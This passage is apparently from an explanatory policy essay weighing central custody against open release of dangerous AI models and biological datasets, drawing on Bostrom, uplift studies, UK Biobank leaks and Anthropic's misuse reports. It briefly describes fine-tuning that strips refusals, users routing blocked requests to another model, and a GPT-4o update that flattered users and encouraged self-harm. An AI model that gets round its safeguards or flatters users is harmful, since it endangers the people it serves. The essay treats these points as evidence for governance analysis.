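# Distributed versus centralised control of dangerous AI models and biological datasets

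## What is being controlled, and what it means to spread control

Some AI models and biological datasets could help people cause harm on a very large scale, for instance by guiding an attack on computer networks or speeding up work on a biological weapon. The same models and datasets are useful to programmers, doctors and vaccine researchers, so someone has to decide who keeps them, who may use them and who can stop harmful use. Proposals range from leaving those decisions to a few companies and agencies to publishing everything for anyone to copy. The proposals cover general AI models, AI models for biology, and biological datasets, which matter both in themselves and as training data.

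### General AI models

A general AI model, such as the kind behind a chatbot, handles many kinds of task, including answering questions, writing software and summarising documents. Developers train one by running examples through it and adjusting a very large set of numbers, its weights, until the outputs improve. The trained weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable computers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the weights costs almost nothing by comparison, which is why so much of the argument over control is about who has them.

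Someone who has a model's weights can change what it does through fine-tuning, which is further training that costs far less than the original training. Bengio and colleagues mention developers who adapt models to minority languages or to medical note-taking. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's trained refusal to help with dangerous requests. Distillation, a related technique, trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher". It uses the teacher's outputs rather than its weights, so keeping the weights secret does not by itself prevent it.

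The danger a model adds depends on its uplift, which is how much it raises a person's chance of completing a task compared with the means they already had. A model that only repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review several experiments that measure uplift. In one, with 153 participants, access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. In another, on eight sets of computer-based biosecurity tasks, novices with AI help were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such results directly, because computer tests and laboratory tests measure different things.

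### Biological AI models

A biological AI model learns mainly from biological data, such as gene or protein sequences, rather than from text. Evo 2 learned from about nine trillion base pairs, the paired chemical units of DNA, and can generate very long new DNA sequences. ESM3, a protein model, produced a working fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. Researchers have used Evo and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of those phages were viable in the laboratory. According to Chan and colleagues, no published study has yet gone all the way from an AI design to a tested new human pathogen.

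These models come from different developers than chatbots do. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) estimated that training RoseTTAFold, a popular model for predicting protein structure, would cost about $10,000, against a reported $63 million for the language model GPT-4. Academic laboratories and start-ups could afford the smaller sum, and many of them routinely publish their work. Those prices are three years old and developers have since built larger biological models, but development is still spread across many groups. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries. Of the 57 leading tools it examined in detail, 82.5% had at least one open component, and 61.5% of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open. Any proposal to keep biological models with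 a few holders therefore has to deal with many copies already in circulation, while a similar proposal for general models starts from a small number of companies.

### Pathogen data and human genetic data

Biological datasets raise two separate concerns. Pathogen data could help someone make a weapon, and human genetic data could expose private facts about the people it describes.

Pathogen data includes the genetic sequences of viruses and bacteria, the structures of their proteins, and functional data, which links a sequence to what the pathogen does, such as how well it spreads. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) worry about what AI models can learn from this data. Their evidence comes from models trained without some of it. When the developers of ESM3 excluded viral proteins from training, the model did noticeably worse on tests about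 viruses. The developers of Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes plants, animals and people, and the model was then poor at predicting the fitness of human viruses.

Bloomfield and colleagues consider functional data the most worrying kind because they think a genome alone is of little use for predicting how a virus will behave in a body. They present this as an assumption and concede that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. They propose sorting pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, with the great majority of biological data in an unrestricted bottom tier.

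With human genetic data, the harm falls on the people in the dataset. A recurring case in this debate is UK Biobank, a British research charity that holds genetic data, scans and health records from about 500,000 volunteers. Researchers never receive names or addresses, but Geekweek's *Alarm wokół UK Biobank. Badacze mogli przypadkowo publikować wrażliwe dane zdrowotne* reports that Guardian journalists used one consenting volunteer's month and year of birth and the details of a major operation to find a matching record in a file that had ended up online. The charity's chief executive replied that it knew of no case in which anyone had identified a participant from its data.

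This difference in harm affects what a custodian (the person or body that holds a dataset or model and decides who may use it) can do to reduce the risk. Removing names and reporting only group totals lowers the privacy risk while leaving medical researchers much of what they need. Nothing similar works for the most dangerous pathogen data, because the hazard lies in the biology that legitimate researchers also want to study. Custodians of both kinds of data need to keep control of them, and health research has longer experience of doing so. The trusted research environment comes from that field. It is a secured computing facility where approved researchers bring their code to the data and take away only results that have passed a check. Bloomfield and colleagues want to use the same kind of facility for the upper levels of pathogen data.

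### What a host can do and a publisher cannot

A developer can host a finished model, keeping the weights and letting other people use the model through a website or a software connection. Or it can release an open-weight model by publishing the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Both hosted and open-weight models vary in how much access they give. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels, from models that no outsider can use, through services that let customers fine-tune a model without receiving its weights, to releases that include the training data and code with no restriction on use.

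Open-weight is not quite the same as open source. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that scientists and programmers traditionally call something open source when its code, data and methods are all public, while many "open" AI releases contain little beyond the weights. But the weights matter most for control, because anyone who has them can change the model, even without the training data.

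Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, who favour tiered access, list the powers that a developer loses over every downloaded copy. They come down to these:

- A host can monitor use, because requests pass through its own computers. A publisher does not see what people do on theirs.
- A host can limit use, by capping the number of requests or by placing filters around the model. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can switch such filters off.
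- A host can update the model, and every user gets the correction at once. A publisher can offer a corrected version, but cannot make anyone adopt it.
- A host can revoke one user's access and leave everyone else's alone.
- A host can withdraw the model altogether.

OpenAI hosts some models and publishes the weights of others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. OpenAI has published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which people now download more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If a similar fault were found in that model, OpenAI could stop distributing it, but existing copies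 would keep working.

Publishers keep some weaker tools. A site such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes hidden fingerprints that help to trace a modified model back to its source, and suggests that developers watch for misuse of comparable hosted models as a clue to how downloaded copies may be misused. Neither method lets a developer see or stop what a particular person is doing with a particular copy. Whoever runs the model becomes responsible for its safeguards, as Microsoft and NVIDIA warn business users in guidance covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. A host has stronger tools, but may monitor use carelessly, cut off the wrong people, or lose the weights to a thief, who could then use them as freely as any downloader.

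The same distinction applies to datasets. According to Arab48's *تسريب بيانات مئات الآلاف من المتطوعين في مشروع الأبحاث الطبية البريطاني* (2026), UK Biobank let approved researchers download data to their own systems until late 2024, then tightened its rules. *UK Biobank seeks to recall downloads after health data breach* (Moran, 2026) reports that in June 2026 it was trying to get those old downloads back and asking for assurances that researchers had deleted their local copies. A custodian in that position can ask researchers to delete the files and threaten to bar them from future access, but it cannot delete the files itself.

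### Ownership, access and authority

Discussions of who "controls" a model or a dataset conflate ownership, access and authority, which different people may hold. Ownership is the recognised claim to the model or dataset. Access is the ability to use it. Authority is the power to decide who gets access, on what terms, and when that access ends.

UK Biobank is centralised in ownership but widely shared in use. A single charity, independent of the government, holds the whole dataset. More than 20,000 medical researchers use it, according to SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach*, but none of them has any say over who else may. It is harder to say who has authority over the data. In April 2026 the charity discovered that sellers were advertising its data on Alibaba's shopping platforms in China. Murray's *Minister of State statement to the House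 of Commons* (2026) gives the British government's account of what followed. The charity cut off the research institutions it had identified as the source, then paused access for everyone else at ministers' request. Removing the advertisements required action by the Chinese government and the company that ran the platform. Before it could reopen, the charity needed approval from the British government's health data controllers. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported in November that it would reopen in phases and vet both researchers and their institutions more strictly.

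An institution can also have authority over something it does not own. Bloomfield and colleagues propose an independent Pathogen Data Board in the United States that would write the rules for classifying new pathogen data and review the most worrying experiments, while the laboratories kept the data. Conversely, the owner of an open-weight model can keep its legal rights after publication but have little practical means of enforcing them. Meta's licence for its published models forbids military use, but Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that the models were used for Chinese military purposes.

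### Two opposite meanings of "distributed"

People who call for distributed control may have either of two arrangements in mind, and the effects are close to opposite.

In one form of distributed control, many parties each hold a full copy. Any holder can act alone, and none can shut another out or stop another from misusing or leaking a copy, so the arrangement is only as safe as its least careful member. UK Biobank distributed data this way for years by letting approved researchers download it. Some of them accidentally posted participants' data when they published their analysis code on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the thousands of researchers who handled their copies properly could not prevent it. Arab48 reports that the charity sent GitHub about 80 legal notices between July and December 2025, and that some of the data stayed online anyway.

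In the other arrangement, each party holds only part of the model or dataset, or one of several keys to it, and enough parties must combine what they hold before anyone can use it. The designers choose how many are enough. This stops a single thief or careless employee from releasing it, but it also stops a party with an urgent and legitimate need from using it alone.

Some systems fall between the two. In federated learning, several institutions train a shared model without sharing their raw data, and Bloomfield and colleagues suggest it as a way for institutions to detect misuse together. No institution has all the data, but each can still read, and lose, everything in its own share. A tenth of a dataset may be quite useful to a thief, whereas a fragment of a key should not be.

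The ambiguity persists partly because people want distribution for different reasons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that some models might enable acute misuse if developers publish the weights, and that others might concentrate a great deal of power if developers keep them private. Someone who mainly fears concentrated power could accept either kind of distribution, but someone who mainly fears misuse has reason to want only the kind in which nobody can act alone.

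### Four arrangements

Most proposals use one of four arrangements or a mixture of them. Under central custody, one or a few custodians hold the whole model or dataset. Open release means publishing a complete copy that anyone may keep. Under graded access, the assessed risk of a model or dataset determines who may use it and how. Under shared custody, no party can use or release the model or dataset unless a set number of others agree. Mixtures are common. UK Biobank, for example, has a central custodian and also grades access by admitting only researchers it has approved. The table describes each arrangement in its unmixed form, assuming that everyone follows the rules and nothing has been stolen.

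| Arrangement | Who can use it | Who can alter it | Who can release it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central custody | The custodian, and any users it admits | The custodian, and users to whom it offers fine-tuning | The custodian | The custodian, or a government with power over it |
| Open release | Anyone with a copy and the computers to run it | Anyone, on their own copy | Anyone who has a copy can pass it on | Nobody, for copies that people already have; websites can remove only what they host |
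| Graded access | Anyone at the lowest tier; approved people at higher tiers | Anyone at the lowest tier; at higher tiers, only as the rules allow | The custodian, within the rules; users can also pass on whatever the rules let them download | The custodian or the body that sets the tiers can cut off a user, but cannot call back a download |
| Shared custody | People whom the set number of parties approve | The parties, once the set number agree | The parties, once the set number agree | Any group of parties whose refusal leaves the others short of the set number |

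## The case for keeping dangerous models and data with few holders

Under central custody, people who could make good use of a model or dataset have to ask for access, and some will be refused. Those who defend central custody for the most dangerous material accept this because wrongly releasing something is much harder to correct than wrongly withholding it. A custodian that withholds a harmless model for a year loses a year of benefits but can then publish it, while a developer that publishes a dangerous model cannot reverse that decision.

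### Release cannot be undone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back once it is drawn. Bostrom thinks people have avoided a black one through luck rather than good policy.

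Nick Bostrom's main example is an imagined history in which a nuclear weapon can be made from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In the imagined history, the physicist who discovered the easy method could persuade colleagues to keep quiet only by telling them why, which would spread the secret. A government could ban the research, but some of the banned physicists would work out the reason, and one of them would eventually talk, or publish on principle. Control would then be far harder than before publication, because the government would have to confiscate glass and batteries and raid people's homes.

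A trained AI model is in one respect easier to withhold than an idea. Anyone clever enough can have the same idea, but training a comparable model also takes a great deal of money and computing power. Functional pathogen data is also hard to reproduce, because someone has to repeat the laboratory work. But these obstacles are temporary, and rivals can also use distillation to build a comparable model with less effort. Bostrom himself calls censorship a stopgap at best, because other people can rediscover what one person hides.

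He still thinks a stopgap can be worthwhile. Under what he calls differential technological development, people try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that protection arrives first or soon after the danger. On this view, a custodian who keeps a model private for two years has achieved something if others use that time to repair software or prepare vaccines. If nobody does, the delay has mostly postponed both the harm and the benefits.

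### One destructive user is enough

Most people do not want to cause mass death, and the threat of punishment deters many of the rest. Bostrom is concerned with those who remain, the "apocalyptic residual", who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. They pose little threat while mass destruction takes the resources of a state, but would become a serious one if a technology let ordinary individuals cause it.

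The more damage a single use of a technology does, the harder the technology can be to use and still threaten civilisation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, Bostrom thinks the great majority of cities might well survive. If the same five people could spend the year making a pathogen that would kill billions from a single release, he expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years. Only one group would have to succeed, and he notes that both the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons.

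Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to carry out such attacks would cut this kind of risk by only 5 or 10%. This is because nobody knows whether a future technology would require one attacker, hundreds, or many thousands. If each order of magnitude is about equally likely, halving the number of willing attackers helps only when the number required falls between the new total and the old one. A halving covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which is roughly 5 to 10% of an uncertainty spanning three to six orders of magnitude.

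The remaining option is to restrict access. For biology, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that fewer people own DNA synthesis machines. He also suggests closer screening of staff in certain laboratories. Screening would work best in a technology's first years, while it still requires specialist equipment and the people able to use it are few enough to check. Hosting an AI model is fairly similar to making DNA to order, whereas publishing its weights is like giving away the synthesis machine.

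The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Bostrom in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He has yet to see a data series that shows this trend for bombs, germs or computer hacking, though people often warn of it. He also worries that policy built around unlikely, extreme scenarios will turn out badly, much as lawyers say that extreme cases make bad law.

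His first point is a good objection to anyone who treats the trend as established, but Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it does not. The mixed results of the uplift experiments that Chan and colleagues reviewed do not settle the question either. The argument therefore supports restricting a model only if that model really does bring mass harm within reach of many more people.

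### Careful holders also make mistakes

Someone who releases something disastrous may not intend harm. In the late 1970s, the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the US Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, believed secrecy protected the nuclear establishment from criticism. Bostrom cites the case as an example of someone who sincerely thinks publication will do good and can act on that belief.

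Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg wrote about the general problem in 2016 and called it the unilateralist's curse. When several well-meaning parties can each take an action alone, the action may go ahead even though it is a bad idea and most of them can see that. For the release of a model, it works like this:

1. Several holders have a copy of the same model. They all want what is best for the world, and each can publish without asking the others.
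2. Publication has a true value, counting all its benefits and harms. Nobody knows what it is.
3. Each holder estimates that value, with some error.
4. Each holder publishes if their own estimate is above zero.
5. One publication settles the matter, because the others cannot call it back.

Suppose that the true value is −1, so that publication would do more harm than good, and that each holder's error follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A holder then publishes by mistake whenever the error is greater than +1, which happens with probability *p* = 15.9%. If the errors are independent, the chance that all *n* holders hold back is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 57.8% with five holders and 82.2% with ten.

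| Number of holders | Chance of release if the true value is −1 | Chance of release if the true value is −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 20.6% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 36.9% |

The most optimistic holder makes the decision for everyone, and the most optimistic of ten people is usually further from the truth than the most optimistic of two. The risk therefore grows with the number of holders, even if each is as careful as before. In this example, the largest of ten errors averages about +1.54, so the most optimistic of the ten will tend to value publication at about +0.5 when its true value is −1. The risk is lower for the plainly terrible ideas in the second column of results, because it takes a bigger error to miss them, but it still rises with the number of holders.

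The figures depend heavily on assuming that holders' errors are independent. If every holder relied on the same faulty safety test, they would all make the same error, and the chance of release would stay at 15.9% however many holders there were. AI developers read the same research and use similar tests, so their errors probably overlap, and the risk probably rises more slowly with the number of holders than the table suggests. But the example also assumes that holders have no bias towards publishing, and a company that expects to gain from publication may well have one.

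The same arithmetic favours many holders when release would be beneficial. If the true value is +1, a single custodian wrongly withholds the model 15.9% of the time, while five independent holders would all withhold it only about once in 10,000 times. So the curse is not a general reason to prefer few holders. It matters most where a bad release would do much more harm than a good one would do good, and defenders of central custody believe this is true of the most dangerous models.

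A single custodian is not necessarily the best arrangement. If the five holders in the example had to decide by majority vote, the chance of a mistaken release would be about 3.1%, well below the 15.9% for a single custodian. The danger comes from letting each of them act alone. A single custodian removes that danger but loses the other four opinions.

It can be hard to say how many holders there are. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, but Bostrom cites Daniel Ellsberg, the former American war planner, who claimed that for much of the Cold War the authority to launch extended several levels down the American chain of command. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, the plotters held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases. For AI companies, the relevant count is of employees who can copy the weights, and there may be many more of them than there are companies.

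### Room to slow down

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) had earlier given a different reason to limit how much developers share, which was concern about competition between them as they approach AI that matches or exceeds human ability. The paper discusses publishing source code and research, but publishing weights spreads a capability at least as directly.

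When everyone has the same methods, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the front. Suppose the leader finishes a very capable system and needs another six months to build and test ways to control it. It can take that time if it has a long lead, but if a rival is just behind, it may lose its place to someone less careful. A developer with a comfortable lead could also accept safety measures that make its system worse at its job, such as running a safe version a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, at least for a while. The more developers are near the front, the more likely it is that one of them will go ahead without adequate safeguards, and the harder it is for all of them to agree to wait.

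The Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* makes the same point with an imagined case. Dr Good, a careful scientist, works out how to build a superintelligent machine. She publishes her findings but holds off switching the machine on until she has tested it. Dr Amoral downloads the findings and switches the machine on.

A developer's lead allows it to slow down, and secrecy does not guarantee a lead. Two companies a month apart have little room to slow down, whether they are secretive or open. Bostrom's argument supports having few holders to the extent that sharing allows the others to keep up. If they would keep up anyway, by hiring each other's staff or making the same discoveries, the leader gives up the benefits of openness and gains little time.

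Bostrom expects openness to do good in the near term, because more people can use what already exists. He says it also lets outside researchers look for safety problems that a developer's own staff may have persuaded themselves to overlook, and makes it less likely that a small group will keep the benefits of advanced AI for itself. He tentatively judges that the tighter race that openness creates, taken by itself, raises the risk of a catastrophe for humanity's long-term future. But he says that someone who cares mainly about people alive now has more reason to want fast progress, and so to favour openness.

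He thinks openness about safety techniques is plainly good, provided that it does not reveal too much else, and he generally welcomes openness about a project's goals and how it is run. He also considers a policy of sharing research now and stopping when AI becomes dangerous, which would bring the early benefits of openness without the later risks. However, this policy would not reassure anyone who fears a monopoly, because the developer could stop sharing whenever it liked.

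### What a custodian can see

Defenders of central custody also say that a custodian can notice misuse and act on it. Some of the most detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). Anthropic develops and hosts the Claude models, so its staff can investigate customers' requests. Alongside many cases of hacking, fraud and surveillance, Anthropic describes five in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. The company believes that no private firm had published such evidence before.

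In the first case, an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants planned research at a military institute that could make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily or evade the immune system. Anthropic's investigators found that the request came from a platform serving dozens of life scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer Claude. In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models confined the researcher to the weakest ones, which Anthropic estimates gave limited, mostly clerical help.

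The filters blocked less in the other three cases. One customer used a much more capable model to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The application was about how a family of viruses that includes smallpox disables the immune system, and the filter let it through because its stated aim was to weaken a virus. The last two cases involved toxins with both medical and harmful uses. Most of that work also went ahead, because Anthropic had designed the filter to keep novices away from known weapons, and these were experts working on new compounds.

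Anthropic says it banned the accounts it linked to these cases and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. In the first case it also told other AI companies and government authorities. It could have done none of this if the users had been running downloaded copies of the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes another part of the same investigation, in which a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on AI models installed on local computers, so it kept working after Anthropic banned his account.

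But detecting misuse did not always stop it. In the first case, the platform's operator returned within days, and the platform's developers had already arranged for another company's model to answer requests that Claude refused. The virus research also continued, with Claude helping to edit its results. A custodian can deny someone access to its own model, but that person may use another, so the case for few holders is stronger if the other holders also refuse. Anthropic's clearest gain was information that governments might otherwise not have had.

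It is also unclear whether Anthropic saw weapons research, since vaccine research may lead to the same requests. Anthropic describes the people involved as working scientists and does not claim that they meant harm. According to The Next Web, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told *The New York Times* that the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the mosquito-borne virus research into a weapon. When Anthropic's staff reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, they found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In the two toxin cases, Anthropic said it banned the users because they were in places where it does not offer its service, a rule it could enforce without deciding whether their research was dangerous.

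Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions, their countries and the specific biological agents because identifying the scientists could put them at risk. That precaution is reasonable, but it prevents independent biologists from checking whether the company judged the research correctly. Outsiders also cannot tell how many worrying projects it missed or how many harmless ones it interrupted. The cases are good evidence that a custodian can notice suspicious patterns, but weaker evidence that it can tell which of them are dangerous.

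Anthropic similarly says that filters cannot reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work, so it wants to offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to users it has vetted. It would check who they are and where they work, and keep records of what they do. This might well catch more misuse. It would also give the company more say over which scientists may use its best models, and more knowledge of their work. Without reliable checks such as these, a holder may have to cut off everyone, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 after the US government intervened.

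### Which models the argument covers

In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he does not think all powerful models should stay with a few companies. At the time, American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Many technology firms had signed a letter defending open weights, and some people had accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business.

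Amodei replied that the company had never advocated "a ban on open-weights models as a category". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, since people pay only for the computing needed to run them. He also thought that a ban on American business use would do nothing to reduce misuse, because legitimate American companies are not the most likely to cause harm.

Amodei proposed that "all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory safety testing". The tests would take place before release and cover cyberattacks, biological risks and alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend). He thinks open-weight models may carry more risk, because developers struggle to guard or monitor them and cannot withdraw the weights. But he wants tests to show whether a particular model is too risky, and he says research may yet make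 open weights safer. He welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. In June 2026 he had also proposed that government be able to block deployments, which would help to enforce the tests.

This position is narrower than "few holders", and it fits the arguments above fairly well. An irreversible release matters little unless the model is dangerous, so it makes sense to test the model first. Amodei is cautious mainly because of biology, where he fears an attacker could move much faster than the people making vaccines. He accepts that testing would have to be global and include China to work, and thinks this may be possible because China has its own reasons to fear biological weapons. If he is wrong about China, a developer outside the agreement could publish what the others had agreed to hold back.

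Anthropic also has a financial interest, because it sells access to hosted models that compete with free open-weight ones. In the same statement, Amodei asked for tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China and for action against large-scale distillation, both of which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. He acknowledges that a ban on Chinese models would have protected American AI companies from competition, but says that protecting them has never been his aim, and his opposition to the ban is some evidence that he is sincere.

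A testing rule could favour Anthropic without anyone intending it to. If one of its models did badly in testing, the company could add filters, limit access to vetted customers and correct the model later. A developer that wanted to publish its model's weights would have to show that the model was safe without those protections.

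## The case for open release

Amodei's statement answered *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (NVIDIA, 2026), an open letter that 25 technology companies, investors and industry groups had published three days earlier, on 24 July 2026. The signatories argue that open-weight models spread the benefits of AI more widely and can make it safer. They ask American policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power.

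### Who signed the letter

A week before the letter, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Shepard reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026) that investors were alarmed and policymakers in Washington raised the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. The letter did not mention China or Moonshot. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, sees it as an attempt to prevent American limits on open weights. He thinks it was reasonable to worry about such limits after the government's intervention over Claude Fable 5.

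The first signatories included NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI joined later. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter listed more than 270 names, including Amazon, Google and SpaceX, but not Anthropic.

Many of these companies would profit from what they ask for. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* points out that NVIDIA sells chips, which a world of many small AI developers would need everywhere. Meta's free models undercut its closed rivals without hurting its advertising business. OpenAI's position is more awkward, because the letter defends distillation as a normal technique, but OpenAI has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of distilling its models in breach of its terms.

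The number of signatories is weak evidence for open release, because most of them stand to gain from cheap, adaptable models, while any misuse would mostly harm other people. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, and Anthropic has a financial interest on the other side.

### Access, competition and customers' control

The signatories argue first that hospitals, universities and small firms can build on an advanced model without training one themselves. These organisations can use small, specialised models for most work and pay for the most capable ones only when a task needs them.

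*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a congressional report, published in November 2026, on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report found that American models could cost up to 30 times as much per token, the small unit of text by which developers charge for use. That comparison covers models running on someone else's computers, and excludes what a company would spend to run one itself. In August 2026, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers may not be typical, but its figures also exclude everyone who runs a model privately.

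The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* attributes part of the price gap between open and closed models to competition. Any company with servers can offer a published model, so competition pushes the price close to the cost of computing. The developer of a closed model decides who may sell access and can charge more.

Open release creates competition among companies that run models, but somebody still has to pay to train them. A developer that publishes its best model has to compete with companies that sell the same model without having paid to train it, so it needs government support or another source of income, such as advertising or chip sales. That may be why American open releases have been irregular. The Manhattan Institute proposes letting leading developers cooperate on security without breaking competition law if they also release capable open-weight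 models on a regular schedule. Even under this proposal, each model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release.

Open release also gives customers more control over their data and the model. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* describes a January 2026 order by a federal judge in New York requiring OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, to news organisations suing it for copyright infringement. OpenAI could comply because the conversations were on its servers. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers keeps those records itself. It can also change the model, as Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, did when it built its own coding model on an earlier Kimi model.

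These are good reasons to publish ordinary models, and Amodei accepts much of this argument. They are weaker reasons to publish a model that is unusually good at attacking computer networks. A hospital summarising medical notes does not need that ability. If a bank needs it to test its own defences, it could receive the weights under a private contract and keep its data in-house, without the weights being released to everyone. Private copies can leak, and the risk grows with their number, but publication guarantees that anyone can get the weights.

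### Outside scrutiny and the software analogy

The signatories compare open-weight models to open-source software, whose code anyone can read, change and share. Much of the internet runs on such software, including the Linux operating system and the Apache web server. Security specialists have long distrusted "security through obscurity", which relies on attackers not knowing how a system works. If the code is public, more people can look for flaws, and everyone can use the fixes.

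Open release makes some kinds of research easier. Researchers who have a model's weights can study its internal workings, fine-tune it to see whether its safeguards survive, and repeat a test years later on exactly the same version. A company that hosts a model may not allow outsiders to inspect or fine-tune it, and may withdraw the old version before anyone can repeat the test. Researchers with the weights also do not need permission from a company whose product they may criticise. Their findings can help other developers protect their own models.

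But faults are harder to find in a model than in a program. Programmers can read source code and often trace a fault to a few lines, whereas nobody can tell what a model will do just by reading its weights. Publishing the weights lets outsiders run more experiments, but it does not make the model transparent in the way that publishing source code does for a program.

The analogy fails most seriously when someone needs to fix a dangerous flaw. A researcher who finds a flaw that lets intruders into a web server usually tells the software's maintainers, and publishes the details only after they have written a patch. Old copies still exist, but the businesses running them have a strong reason to install the patch, because they are the ones intruders will attack if they don't.

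Suppose a researcher discovers that an open-weight model gives useful help with a biological weapon. The developer can publish a corrected version, and a hospital that uses the model for paperwork may well install it, but someone who wants the weapon will keep the old version. Corrections make open-source software safer because the people endangered by a flaw can choose to install them. That mechanism does not work here, because the person who decides whether to install the correction is not the person in danger.

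The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European Open Digital Ecosystems* gives this difference as a reason to say "open-weight" rather than "open-source". The letter's signatories partly accept the point, writing that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control", but they argue that defenders need equally capable models and that a prohibition would be the wrong response. That argument is about whether the benefits are worth the risk, which the history of open-source software cannot settle.

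### Single points of failure

Closed models also carry risks. The signatories point out that thieves can steal them, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders do not notice. If society depends on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure.

The argument that open release avoids a single point of failure is strongest when the failure is a loss of service. If a host's computers go down, or a government orders it to cut people off, everyone who relies on its model loses access at once. Many separate copies, run by different hosts, would prevent that.

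The case for open release is much less convincing when it rests on the risk of theft. Publishing a dangerous model's weights would give everyone what a thief would otherwise have to steal. The risk of theft is a good reason for a developer to improve its security, and possibly not to train the model at all, but it is not a reason to publish the weights.

Having many copies of a model also does not guarantee variety. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists whose analysis Howard cites in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), warned that licensing could leave everyone dependent on a handful of similar models with the same weaknesses. But weaknesses can also be shared when thousands of companies adapt one free model. According to the Manhattan Institute, developers increasingly start from the Chinese models Qwen or DeepSeek, which independent testers found easier than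 American ones to manipulate into ignoring their safeguards. Variety depends on having several developers as well as many copies, so open release increases it only if more developers can afford to train models.

### The argument from liberty

Jeremy Howard's essay goes further than the letter, though he wrote it three years earlier. Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, was replying to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and discussed licences for the companies that build or deploy them. Many of the people who wrote it had links to OpenAI and Google.

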